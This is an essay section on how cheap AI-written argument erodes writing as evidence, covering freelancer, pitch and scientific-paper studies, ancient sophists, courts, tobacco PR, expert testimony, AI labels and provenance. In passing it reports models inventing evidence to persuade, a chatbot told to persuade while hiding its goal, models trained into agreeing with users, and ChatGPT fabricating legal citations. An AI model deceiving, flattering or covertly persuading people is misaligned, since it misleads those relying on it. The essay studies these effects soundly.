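In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post tasks and workers apply with a price and a short letter. The jobs attracted 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. The researchers had a language model score letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they were tailored to the job. They also measured the time workers took between opening a job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

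| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that raised the chance of being hired as much as a letter one standard deviation better | $26 | $15 |
| Change in a hired worker's chance of finishing with a five-star rating, per extra point | +1.7 percentage points | None |

Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored letters and were more likely to do the job well. In 2024, time spent predicted good work almost as strongly as before. But among letters written with the job site's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower on tailoring, so an employer could no longer infer effort from the letter.

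The letters' scores were more spread out in 2024 than before, so employers could still see that one letter was better than another. But they could no longer tell from the difference who would do better work. Similarly, the reader of the two school essays could correctly judge that one is better written and still learn nothing about the short week.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which letters carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures are predictions from a model fitted to the earlier data, not observed results.

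In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, a second team, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), used data from the same site to study the launch of its AI tool in April 2023. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and an employer's decision to contact the applicant fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell which were which. Workers who still tailored their letters by hand therefore lost much of the benefit of doing so.

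Employers adjusted within a month, and those who had recently hired someone for similar work adjusted most. Employers also began to rely more on workers' records on the site, and the correlation between those records and being contacted rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages in the five months after the launch. This is consistent with the simulation, which mainly predicts a change in who gets hired.

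These employers got feedback that readers of arguments usually lack. Someone who hires a programmer because of a good letter finds out within days whether the website works, but someone who changes her mind about the four-day school week because of a good essay may never find out whether she was right. She could therefore go on trusting good essays long after they have stopped being informative.

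The letters may also have kept some of their value as evidence. Most workers submitted the tool's draft with little or no change, but the same worker was more likely to get an offer after spending longer on editing. An extra standard deviation of editing time was associated with a 0.29 percentage point increase in the offer rate, about two-thirds of the average rate for AI-assisted letters. This is hard to reconcile with Galdin and Silbert's finding that AI letters scored lower when they took longer. Employers may have valued edits that a tailoring score doesn't capture, or workers may have edited most carefully when applying for jobs that already suited them.

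Cover letters are an imperfect comparison for arguments, because an employer reads one to learn about the writer, and a short letter contains little that she can check. An essay about schools also cites studies that a reader can check. But the cover-letter data show how quickly simply having written a good text can stop being evidence.

### Experts and pretenders

A pitch for a new business is closer to an argument. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments run in 2023 in which 343 people wrote pitches for jobs or start-up ideas. Each person wrote about a field they had worked in and one they had not, such as data science and management consulting, and could then improve each pitch with ChatGPT. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert. The researchers told them which pitches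 ChatGPT had helped with.

The evaluators rated the pitches written with ChatGPT slightly higher but didn't think more of the writers were experts. On average, they put the probability that a writer was an expert at 45% with or without ChatGPT, when half of the writers were experts. But they found it harder to tell which half, and Cowgill and colleagues estimate that the evaluators' errors rose by 4–9%, depending on how error is measured. The simplest measure, the average squared error, rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could be due to chance.

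The damage was probably small because there was little information to lose. Someone who answered 50% every time would have had a squared error of 0.25, lower than the evaluators' error even without ChatGPT. Across the whole experiment, the evaluators gave at least a 60% chance of expertise to 36% of the experts and 32% of the non-experts, so a rating that high had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.15. People who worry about AI's effect on written persuasion may be overestimating how well readers judged it before.

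ChatGPT made the evaluators *more* accurate about writers from non-English-speaking countries. Among these writers, it improved experts' pitches more than non-experts', perhaps because people who know a field also know its English vocabulary and can spot the model's mistakes. So whether a tool weakens a signal depends on whom it helps most. For arguments, that means it depends on whether the tool helps people with true claims more than people with false ones.

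Evaluators also offered about $2 more for a background check or market research when ChatGPT had helped with the pitch, on top of a baseline of roughly $37. They seem to have realised that the text was weaker evidence and wanted evidence that was harder to produce. In Vaccari's model, employers can turn to a supervised work trial, where AI can't do the work for the applicant.

Wright told Columbia Business School that the findings apply to nearly any field where persuasion and expertise meet, including politics. That seems right for readers who use an essay to judge whether its author knows the subject, because the evaluators were also judging expertise. But they weren't judging whether the business would succeed, and an expert can write a good pitch for a bad idea.

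### Scientific papers

Scientific papers argue for conclusions, and some scientists now write them with language models. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million papers that scientists posted online between 2018 and June 2024, usually before peer review. It used word patterns in the abstracts to estimate which authors had begun writing with a language model. Those authors then posted 36–60% more papers than similar authors who had not, depending on the archive.

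The researchers then used sentence and word length to measure how complex each paper's writing was, and compared this with whether a journal or conference had published the paper. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among papers written with AI. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference.

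A reader who knows which papers involved AI can still use the reversed signal, by counting complex prose against those papers and in favour of the rest. A reader who doesn't know learns less from complex prose, because the two patterns partly cancel out.

Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the reversal. Authors with weak results may be more likely to use a model, and reviewers may have marked papers down for sounding like AI. The detection method also misses authors who edit the model's text heavily, and they may be the most careful. Publication is also an imperfect measure of whether a paper is right.

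*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined all 6,957 papers submitted to the management journal *Organization Science* between January 2021 and February 2026. Submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release, and papers written largely by AI accounted for nearly all of the increase. By February 2026, most submissions involved some AI writing, according to Rediff's *AI Impact* (2026).

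The new submissions were also much harder to read, by 1.28 standard deviations on a standard readability scale. Gartenberg and colleagues treat this as a decline in writing quality. Kusumegi and colleagues describe much the same change, but they reversed the scale, so hard-to-read text counts as complex writing, which had been a sign of merit. Long words and sentences were never obviously a virtue, and this sign was always fragile because it worked only as long as careful scientists happened to write that way.

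Fluent English was also an unfair sign of quality, since it favoured native speakers. In EDHEC's *Think differently*, a reviewer who had just read a plagiarised, largely AI-generated paper still argues that skilled use of AI could help people whom journals have long excluded. This hasn't happened yet at *Organization Science*, where teams from universities outside the English-speaking world were among the most likely to use AI for writing. It didn't help them in review and may have hurt them.

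The journal's editors reject almost all papers that AI has largely written, many of them before review. Expert readers can apparently still recognise weak work behind polished text, though we can't tell from the figures whether they sometimes reject good work because of how it sounds. Screening these papers takes a great deal of unpaid time, and Gartenberg and colleagues write that "the humans are getting tired". Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* also reports some AI involvement in over 30% of reviews. The heavily AI-written reviews concentrate more on theory and less on data, which makes them poorly suited to judging a paper with an elegant theory and a bad sample.

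### arXiv stops accepting unreviewed position papers

Some gatekeepers have stopped trying to judge the text themselves. arXiv is a free online archive where scientists post papers, mostly before peer review. On 31 October 2025 it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would accept review articles (surveys of existing research) and position papers (arguments for a view) only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Authors have to supply proof of this, according to The Decoder.

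Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes arXiv's explanation that language models had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially those that report no new research. 404 Media reported that arXiv described many of the review articles as "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv also said it might extend the rule to other subjects if they had the same problem.

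Of these cases, this is the closest to the reader's school essays, because a position paper's main contribution is its argument. The volunteers who moderate arXiv could presumably have judged many of the papers, given time, but they had too many to read. So arXiv now posts a position paper only after reviewers have accepted it. Even sound papers have to wait, and some of the reviewers may be using AI themselves.

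### Smooth arguments

Polished writing can also make an argument harder to assess for people who do read it. A commenter on an essay in the magazine The Argument used to form a view on a disputed question by reading several articles on each side, and could usually sense which points the other side had most trouble answering. The commenter says that when AI has smoothed all the articles, each one sounds about right and they seem to talk past one another, so it is unclear where they actually disagree.

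In the school essays, for example, suppose the strongest point for the short week is that teachers stay longer in districts that adopt it, and the other side has no answer. A human opponent might skip the point or reply so clumsily that the weakness is obvious. A model can write a confident paragraph about the many causes of staff turnover, which reads like an answer although it doesn't dispute the figures. Readers would then struggle to spot a point that one side can't answer.

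The essay's author, Jerusalem Demsas, thinks that when everyone's arguments sound cogent, undecided readers will have to choose on the strength of the arguments themselves. This may be true of readers who have time to examine an argument closely. It would be an improvement in one respect, as the commenter concedes, because a correct position would no longer lose just because a poor writer defended it. But another commenter points out that most people have other jobs and must decide what is worth reading before they read it, and polish used to help them decide.

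The complaint rests on one reader's experience, and no study here measures how common it is. But it suggests that a reader comparing two polished essays can list the main facts in each and check whether the other essay addresses them, instead of asking which is more convincing. If the essay against the short week doesn't address whether teachers stay longer, the reader has found an omission that was hidden by its fluent paragraph on staff turnover.

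## How did earlier societies deal with persuasion for hire?

People could buy convincing arguments long before computers could write them. In Athens in the fifth century BC, citizens argued their own cases before large juries and decided policy by open debate. Travelling teachers called sophists charged for lessons in speaking. According to Diogenes Laertius in *Vitae philosophorum*, Protagoras, one of the best-known sophists, was the first to charge a hundred minae (about 10,000 days' pay for a skilled worker). Diogenes also says that Protagoras organised debating contests, taught rival pleaders the tricks of their trade, and was the first to hold that every question has two opposing sides. Diogenes wrote more than 600 years later, so the details may well be wrong.

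### The sophists and their critics

Critics accused Protagoras of teaching people to make the weaker argument the stronger. Aristotle, in *Rhetoric*, illustrates this with a line of defence from Corax, an early writer on public speaking. A weak man on trial for assault argues that someone so weak was unlikely to attack anybody. A strong man argues that he was unlikely to do it too, because he knew everyone would suspect him. Aristotle accepts the first argument but calls the second spurious, and he thinks people were right to object to Protagoras's training. A jury learns almost nothing from the strong man's argument, because he could use it just as easily if he were guilty.

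*Dissoi Logoi* ("contrasting arguments"), an anonymous Greek treatise that probably dates from around 400 BC, argues both sides of one question after another. It first argues that good and bad are the same thing, because illness is bad for the patient and good for the doctor. It then argues that they must be different, because otherwise anyone who had ever done his relatives good would also have done them harm. The chapter on truth points out that an accusation of temple robbery uses the same words whether or not the robbery happened, and that the jurors were not there to see.

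Plato objected that this kind of persuasion works on people who don't know the subject. In one of his dialogues Gorgias, another famous teacher of speaking, boasts that an orator would beat a doctor in a contest before an assembly for the post of city physician. Socrates gets him to admit that this is true only if the assembly knows nothing about medicine. Socrates also distinguishes persuasion that gives people knowledge, as a lesson in arithmetic does, from persuasion that only makes them believe. He thinks orators in court do the latter, since nobody could teach so many people such important matters in so short a time. He also calls rhetoric a form of flattery, a knack for pleasing people, like cookery.

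Gorgias gives a better example, from visiting patients with his brother, a doctor. When patients refused medicine or surgery and his brother couldn't persuade them, Gorgias could. The patients still didn't know whether the treatment would work, but Gorgias was arguing on behalf of someone who knew more about it than they did, and they could see whom he was arguing for.

Aristotle's *Rhetoric* defends its subject against complaints like Plato's. Aristotle argues that some audiences can't follow an expert's reasoning, so even a speaker who knows the truth needs other ways to convince them. He also thinks people should learn to argue both sides so that they can see the facts clearly and answer an opponent who argues unfairly, not so that they can mislead anyone. His boldest claim is that the facts do not support both sides equally well, and that what is true is almost always easier to prove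 and to believe.

However, people can believe a claim that hasn't been proved. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a model that could invent evidence made people believe false claims about as easily as true ones. Aristotle may still be right that true claims are easier to prove to a listener who can tell a real proof from a fake one.

Aristotle thought truth needed help to win. He praised the Areopagus, an Athenian court, for barring speakers from raising irrelevant matters, and compared stirring a judge's anger or pity to warping a carpenter's rule before using it. He thought assemblies needed such bans less, because citizens debating policy were deciding their own affairs, while jurors were deciding other people's and tended to give in to the speakers. He also distinguished the arguments a speaker invents from evidence that exists before anyone speaks, such as witnesses,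 contracts and, in his day, statements extracted by torture.

### Carneades in Rome

In 155 BC Athens sent three philosophers to Rome to persuade the Senate to lift a fine of about 500 talents for sacking the town of Oropus. One of them was Carneades, head of the school that Plato had founded. He is said to have given a public lecture defending justice and, the next day, another arguing against it. Lactantius, who tells the story with disapproval in *The Divine Institutes*, places the statesman Cato in the audience and claims that Carneades collected all the arguments for justice only so that he could overthrow them.

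According to Plutarch's *Life of Cato the Elder*, young Romans flocked to hear the Athenian envoys, and Cato feared that the young men would come to care more about words than about military achievement. He told the Senate to vote on the Athenians' request quickly, so that men who could talk their way to anything they wanted would go back to their schools in Greece. Pliny's *Natural History* says Cato wanted them gone because it was hard to tell where the truth lay while Carneades, one of the envoys, was speaking. Plutarch thinks Cato simply disliked philosophy and everything Greek. *The Embassy of 155 B.C.* notes that the Senate had expelled philosophers and teachers of rhetoric not long before, which fits Plutarch's explanation.

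Very little of this comes from people who were there. Carneades wrote nothing. The historian Polybius was in Rome at the time, but his account of the embassy is almost entirely lost. Gellius, in *Noctes Atticae*, cites him on how the three men spoke (Carneades vehemently) and doesn't mention any lectures on justice. *Plato, Carneades, and Cicero's Philus* (Hahm, 2009) describes a dialogue Cicero wrote about a century after the embassy, in which a character called Philus attacks justice and claims to be following Carneades. Yet in 45 BC Cicero was still unsure why the embassy had come, according to *Interpréter l'ambassade des trois philosophes en 155* (2007). Lactantius relied on Cicero and wrote more than 450 years after the event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades* reports that scholars have doubted every part of the story, including whether Carneades gave the lectures.

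There is much better evidence that Carneades' school argued both sides of questions as a method of inquiry. He also had an answer to the difficulty that Pliny attributes to Cato. He held that nobody can be certain of an impression, however convincing, but people can check whether it fits with their other impressions and whether anything about the circumstances makes it suspect. The more checks it passes, the more confidence it deserves, and people can check more thoroughly when more is at stake.

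A listener could apply that test to any speaker. Cato's remedy worked only because Carneades was one man and Rome could send him home. Even then, it came too late to stop the Senate from reducing the fine, which ancient authors cited in *Interpréter l'ambassade* report was cut from 500 talents to 100.

### Advocates in court

In ancient Athens, litigants usually had to speak for themselves in court, but they could pay someone else to write the speech. Pliny's claim that Isocrates sold one speech for 20 talents, or tens of thousands of days' wages, is hard to believe. Modern courts in England and the United States let paid advocates speak in person, but they restrict how juries may use the advocates' speeches.

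American judges routinely instruct jurors that what lawyers say is not evidence. If a prosecutor says in her opening speech that a garage owner billed dozens of customers for wheel bearings he never replaced, but calls no witnesses and produces no documents to support the claim, the jury must not rely on it. Professional rules also forbid her to tell jurors that she personally believes a witness. In England, a barrister generally has to take any case within her field that comes with a proper fee, whether or not she believes the client, so her decision to argue the case is not evidence that the client is innocent.

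The evidence has to come from somewhere other than the lawyers' arguments. A former mechanic swears that the owner told him to put the old bearings back, and he can go to prison if he is lying. In cross-examination, the defence lawyer asks whether he saw what the customers were charged and whether the owner had sacked him the week before. The jury hears him answer a lawyer who is trying to discredit him, which they could not do by reading his written statement.

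Questioning him would not reveal what the prosecution had left out. Suppose inspectors examined twenty of the garage's cars and found old bearings in five. A prosecutor who mentioned only those five would be telling the truth, just like the essay writer who reports only the five favourable school districts out of twenty. But the prosecution must disclose material that helps the defence, so the defence lawyer can learn about the other fifteen cars and tell the jury.

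Lawyers also owe duties to the court. They must not knowingly make false statements or offer false evidence, and they must point out binding legal decisions that hurt their case, even if the other side has missed them. They can lose the right to practise if they break these rules. But a defence lawyer doesn't have to volunteer facts that hurt her client, because finding those is her opponent's job.

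These rules often fail when a witness is honestly mistaken. Mistaken identifications contributed to well over half of the American convictions that DNA testing later overturned, even though those cases also had perjury laws and cross-examination. Trials are also slow and expensive, which is one reason some researchers want AI systems to play the opposing advocates. And trials depend on making jurors hear both sides, which nobody can require of newspaper readers.

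### Bernays and the tobacco companies

Jurors know that someone is paying the lawyers, but Edward Bernays, an American who helped found the public relations industry, often hid the client from the audience. In *Propaganda* (1928) he explained that a modern bacon seller would get doctors to say publicly that bacon was wholesome, because many people do what their doctors advise. A year later, working for the American Tobacco Company, he arranged for women to smoke in New York's Easter parade and had them call their cigarettes "torches of freedom". Newspapers covered it as a protest for women's equality.

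Women were already taking up smoking, so it is hard to know how many more did so because of Bernays. But newspaper readers did not know that a cigarette company was behind the protest, so they had no reason to discount it as they would an advertisement.

By the end of 1953 several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the heads of the largest American tobacco companies hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. In January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They claimed there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and promised to pay for research into the question.

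Tobacco companies only needed smokers to think that scientists were still arguing about whether smoking causes lung cancer, because that gave smokers a reason to put off quitting. In 1969 an executive at one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". The companies paid for research into other possible causes of cancer, publicised scientists who doubted the link and pressed journalists to report both sides. Some of what they said was true, because lung cancer does have other causes and a correlation alone doesn't prove causation.

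The tobacco companies lost the scientific argument long before anyone proved that they had been arguing in bad faith. In 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The best evidence of deception began to come out only in 1994, when an anonymous sender gave thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's internal papers to Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco. Lawsuits by American states then forced the industry to hand over millions more. The papers showed that company researchers had privately accepted much of what the companies publicly disputed.

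In 1998 the largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to shut down the organisations through which they had run much of the campaign. In 2006, 52 years after the "Frank Statement", federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the industry had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public about the dangers of smoking. Journalists and scientists had disputed the companies' claims for decades, but had no power to make anyone produce a memo or answer questions under oath.

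### What is different about language models

McKenna's phrase for AI persuasion is "sophistry on steroids", but the sophists resemble language models less in some respects than in others.

| | Sophist or speechwriter | Lawyer in court | Tobacco campaign | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Very high for the most famous | High, usually by the hour | Many millions of dollars | Almost nothing per essay |
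| Scale | One crowd at a time | One case at a time | One message to millions | Separate conversations with millions |
| Tailoring | To the crowd | To the judge or jury | To large groups | To each listener |
| Who can use it | Those who can pay | Both sides, but not always equally well | Rich organisations | Almost anyone |
| Who can be punished | The speaker | Lawyers and witnesses | The companies and their executives | The user or developer, if a court can identify them |

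Tailoring may be the least important of these differences, since it added little in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The low price also helps people who want to rebut paid persuasion. In 1954 a health charity could not have afforded to answer the tobacco companies point by point in 400 newspapers. Today it could write the answers for almost nothing, though it would still have to get people to read them.

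Liability is harder to apply to AI. Rome could send Carneades home, and Diogenes Laertius reports that the Athenians expelled Protagoras and burned his books for what he wrote about the gods, though this may never have happened. A court can imprison a witness or end a lawyer's career. None of these penalties would deter a language model, so they work only on the people who build or use it.

Requiring advocates to sign their arguments is sometimes enough to hold them responsible. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He knew whom to fine because lawyers have to sign what they file. But if someone uses a model to send a school board hundreds of essays under made-up names, there is no real signature to trace.

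Cross-examination is also much less effective with a model, because the model never saw the mechanic put the old bearings back, and the threat of prison would not make its answers more careful. A lawyer could still question it for hours and might catch it in a contradiction.

Exposing a campaign could also become harder. The tobacco campaign needed a large staff for decades. Employees wrote memos, and some eventually talked. One person with a language model could run a smaller version with no colleagues to testify against him. An AI company's records of his requests might expose him, but not if he ran a freely available model on his own computer.

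Other old remedies work even when there is no speaker to punish. A court can exclude irrelevant material, and a judge can tell jurors that a speech is not evidence, whether a barrister or a machine wrote it. Listeners can hear the other side and check the contract for themselves. In 1964 the Surgeon General's advisers reviewed thousands of scientific papers and rejected the tobacco companies' case, thirty years before anyone outside the industry read its memos.

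## Can trust in the source replace judging the argument?

Source trust means believing a claim because of who makes it, not because of the reasons given. Hardly any smokers could have read the thousands of papers that the Surgeon General's advisory committee reviewed, but they could find out how he had chosen its members. Luther Terry, the Surgeon General, let the tobacco companies strike names off the list of candidates and excluded anyone who had already taken a public position on smoking. When the committee then found against the companies, people who knew no medicine had good reason to trust its conclusion.

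### Choosing between experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between two people who both claim expertise and contradict each other. He assumes she can't become an expert before she has to decide. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use, and AI that can argue convincingly for anything affects some of them much more than others.

| Evidence | Example: two researchers disagree about the four-day school week | Effect of cheap argument |
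|---|---|---|
| How well they argue | One answers every objection and the other doesn't | Much weaker, if they can use a model |
| Whether other experts agree | Most education researchers side with one of them | Weaker, if the others rely on the same models |
| Qualifications and ratings | One has a doctorate in education | Weaker, if people earn them with work a model could write |
| Interests and biases | One advises a company that sells school timetables | No direct effect |
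| Past record | One correctly predicted the results of earlier reforms | No direct effect |

Most of the premises in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning outsiders can't tell whether they are true. A lay listener therefore can't judge the argument directly, but she may learn something from how the debate goes. Suppose one researcher has a reply to all of her opponent's evidence, while he never answers hers. Goldman thinks the listener can reasonably take this as a sign that the first researcher knows more, even if the listener can't tell whether the replies are any good. He puts much less weight on quick, smooth delivery, because well-coached witnesses have that too.

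In a written exchange, the weaker researcher can use a language model to reply to everything too, so the listener loses both the sign Goldman distrusted and the one he thought more reliable. A live debate without devices would preserve some of the difference between the researchers, though both could rehearse with a model beforehand.

The listener might count how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to show that extra experts add weight only if they are at least partly independent of one another. Let X(H) and Y(H) be the events that experts X and Y believe claim H. The likelihood ratio for both of them believing it is:

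P(X(H)|H) / P(X(H)|not H) × P(Y(H)|X(H), H) / P(Y(H)|X(H), not H)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that X believes 80% of the true claims in her field and 20% of the false ones. She is then four times as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false, so her word should raise an undecided listener's confidence from 50% to 80%. If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, his agreement adds nothing. It also adds nothing if he adopts only 40% of her views but is equally likely to adopt the true and the false ones. If Y has run his own study and is as reliable as X, his agreement should raise the listener's confidence to 94%.

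Y's agreement can add evidence even if he starts from X's reasons, as long as he looks for objections she missed. If he accepts 90% of her true conclusions and 60% of her false ones, the listener should be 86% confident in a conclusion he accepts. But nine researchers who each ask the same model to summarise the evidence on the short week may provide little more evidence than one, even if they have never met. Goldman already thought that experts in the same field often share influences, and a popular model is another shared influence.

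AI models don't change who stands to gain from a claim. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies paid for by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. Companies may have sponsored studies of better drugs, so the gap doesn't prove bias. But a listener should expect a company's study to be favourable, so an unfavourable one would be striking.

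Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence of all, though a lay person often can't get it. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* casts doubt on whether lay people who try to pick the better expert reliably reach a better-justified judgement. If they don't, someone who finds the experts divided may do better to stay undecided.

### Vigilance

Listeners may already do much of what Goldman recommends without thinking about it. Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues proposed in 2010 that people exercise "epistemic vigilance", checking what others tell them as they take it in. They notice whether a speaker seems competent and well-meaning, has been right before, or hesitates, and whether the claims fit what they already know. Some of this is learned, such as discounting advertisements. Mercier later collected evidence that most propaganda and advertising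 fails to change minds. If vigilance works this well, convincing arguments that are easy to produce should do limited harm, because people will ignore a good case from a source they have no reason to trust.

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, argues that language models can get past these checks without deceiving anybody. Vigilant people look for reasons to doubt a source, and a model gives them few, since it writes fluently, seems patient and has nothing visible to gain. Maynard calls such traits "honest non-signals" because the model really has them, but they don't indicate what they would in a person. Someone who explains a technical subject fluently has usually studied it, and someone who answers questions patiently for an hour has given up an hour, but neither is true of a model.

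Maynard argues that people have learned to discount a salesman's praise because it obviously takes little effort and he obviously wants their money, while a model's text looks as though it took effort and nobody seems to profit from it. He adds that users often ask a model whether an argument is good or a source is reliable, and so hand over the checking too. Developers also train models partly on which answers people prefer, which teaches the models to agree with their users. This agreement resembles flattery, but without the ulterior motive that would make a listener suspicious.

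Nobody has tested this hypothesis directly, as Maynard acknowledges. He expects the effect to shrink when users are warned that the AI may mislead them, know the subject, compare other sources or see the AI make mistakes. The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues partly supports him, since quiz takers grew warier of Claude's wrong answers. But those answers still misled many of them, even though they knew Claude might not be helpful. Maynard also speculates that educated users may be more vulnerable, because they use AI more and feel sure they would notice a problem. They might equally learn faster from experience.

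### Telling people that an AI wrote it

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested whether telling readers that an AI wrote a message makes it less persuasive. In July 2024 they showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

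The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the label made no clear difference. Readers who thought an AI had written the message moved about one point less than those who thought a human expert had (95% confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 more), and almost exactly as much as readers who saw no label. The labels also had no clear effect on how accurate readers thought the message was or whether they would share it. Older readers were an exception, and moved less when the message was labeled as written by an AI than when it was labeled as written by a human.

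It's unclear how much the label should have mattered, since readers who had checked the facts had no reason to care about it. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected factual errors in the messages, which made them safer to trust than messages outside the study. They had also called the AI an expert, and a less flattering label might have had a different effect.

Other experiments have found that people rate arguments lower when they are labelled as AI-written. In one described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, people judged the same arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author instead of a human. But people can rate an argument as less persuasive and still change their minds just as much.

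*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared the kind of notice that the new European rule requires with a more informative one. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with a model that argued for one of 60 policies. Its instructions were to persuade them with facts and to hide that goal. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent AI label. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

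The plain label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In all three groups, 98–99% said so afterwards. The instructions revealed what the campaign behind the chatbot wanted, which is the evidence about interests that Goldman recommends considering. People who saw the instructions also reported arguing back more and were more critical of the campaign.

The experiment can't show which part of the notice mattered. The order to hide the goal may have put people off more than the goal itself did. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which AI had already proved persuasive. They warn that people may get used to such notices. A campaign could also lie about its instructions, so they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

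An AI label might make an AI more persuasive in some conversations. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a language model that argued for the view they had rejected. Tomaino and his co-author told some of them that the model was another participant. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, using fewer words like "but" and "however", and changed their minds more.

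Participants in pilot studies said that an AI's position was fixed or that it couldn't really hold an opinion, so there was little point in trying to persuade it. People argued more, and the AI's advantage shrank, when the researchers told them that the AI could be persuaded or gave them the goal of persuading their partner. The advantage disappeared when people received a single message that they couldn't reply to, which fits the result Gallegos and colleagues got with written messages.

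The evidence from other conversations is mixed. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports a study in which a model reduced such beliefs whether people thought it was a machine or a person. Perhaps people care less about winning the argument when the dispute is about facts. PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* describes debates in which people who thought their opponent was an AI changed their views more. But participants formed that belief themselves, so they may have guessed "AI" because the arguments were good. A University of Michigan study of 482 people, reported in Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?*, found that an AI's disagreement about a personal dilemma didn't significantly reduce their confidence in their own choice. The study did not compare the AI with a human adviser.

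Arguing back makes people harder to persuade, even when they are wrong. Tomaino explains that people who argue think of more reasons for their original view, and those reasons strengthen their belief in it.

### Signatures and credentials

A label is only as honest as the person who attaches it. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, call for technical systems that establish provenance, meaning a verifiable record of where a text, image or claim came from. One existing system is Content Credentials, an open standard backed by companies including Adobe and Microsoft and used mainly for images and video. If a newspaper signs a photograph this way, the process works roughly as follows:

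1. The newspaper's software computes a hash of the file, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single pixel.
2. It writes a record containing the hash and details such as the newspaper's name and any edits.
3. It signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only the newspaper should have.
4. It attaches a certificate from an organisation that has checked the newspaper's identity and vouches for the matching public key.
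5. The reader's software uses the public key to check the signature, then computes the hash again and compares it with the one in the record.

If everything matches, someone with the newspaper's key signed the record and nobody has changed the photograph since. This proves where the photograph came from, but the photographer might have staged the scene, and the caption might be false. Someone could sign an essay on the short week in the same way, and it would pass every step even if it reported five favourable districts and left out fifteen others. A signature also doesn't prove that a person wrote the words.

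A missing signature proves very little, because most honest writers don't sign their work, many websites remove signatures from uploaded files, and copying the text of a signed essay into an email leaves the signature behind.

Signatures identify a publisher, but a school board that receives hundreds of essays under made-up names needs to know how many people sent them. Researchers have proposed personhood credentials for this. An issuer, such as a government office, would check that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, and then store one on her phone. When she wrote to the board, her phone would prove that it held a valid credential without revealing whose it was. The board's website would also receive a code that stayed the same whenever she used that site but was different on every other site, so she couldn't pose as two people there and two sites couldn't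 track her by comparing codes.

The board would then know that 300 essays were submitted with 300 different credentials, but not who wrote them. The holders could all have pasted in text from the same model, and some might have sold or lent their credentials. Goldman's question about independence would remain, but one person could no longer easily pretend to be 300.

### What relying on reputation costs

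In January 1913 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy received a letter full of unfamiliar formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan, an unknown clerk in Madras. Other Cambridge mathematicians had already turned Ramanujan away. Hardy could not work out some of the formulas, but he decided they had to be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. He was right to take Ramanujan seriously, although some of Ramanujan's other claims, about prime numbers, were wrong.

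Hardy's reasoning depended on how hard it was to make up such impressive formulas. A professor who receives a stack of machine-written theorems every week can't reason that way, and may read only letters from people she has heard of. Suppose 1,000 strangers send her ten good ideas between them, and 20 colleagues send her eight. Reading only her colleagues' letters is a sensible use of her time, since 40% of them are good compared with 1% of the strangers'. But she misses more than half of the good ideas. If everyone in her field does the same, their agreement becomes weaker evidence, because they never hear from outsiders who might have found their mistakes.

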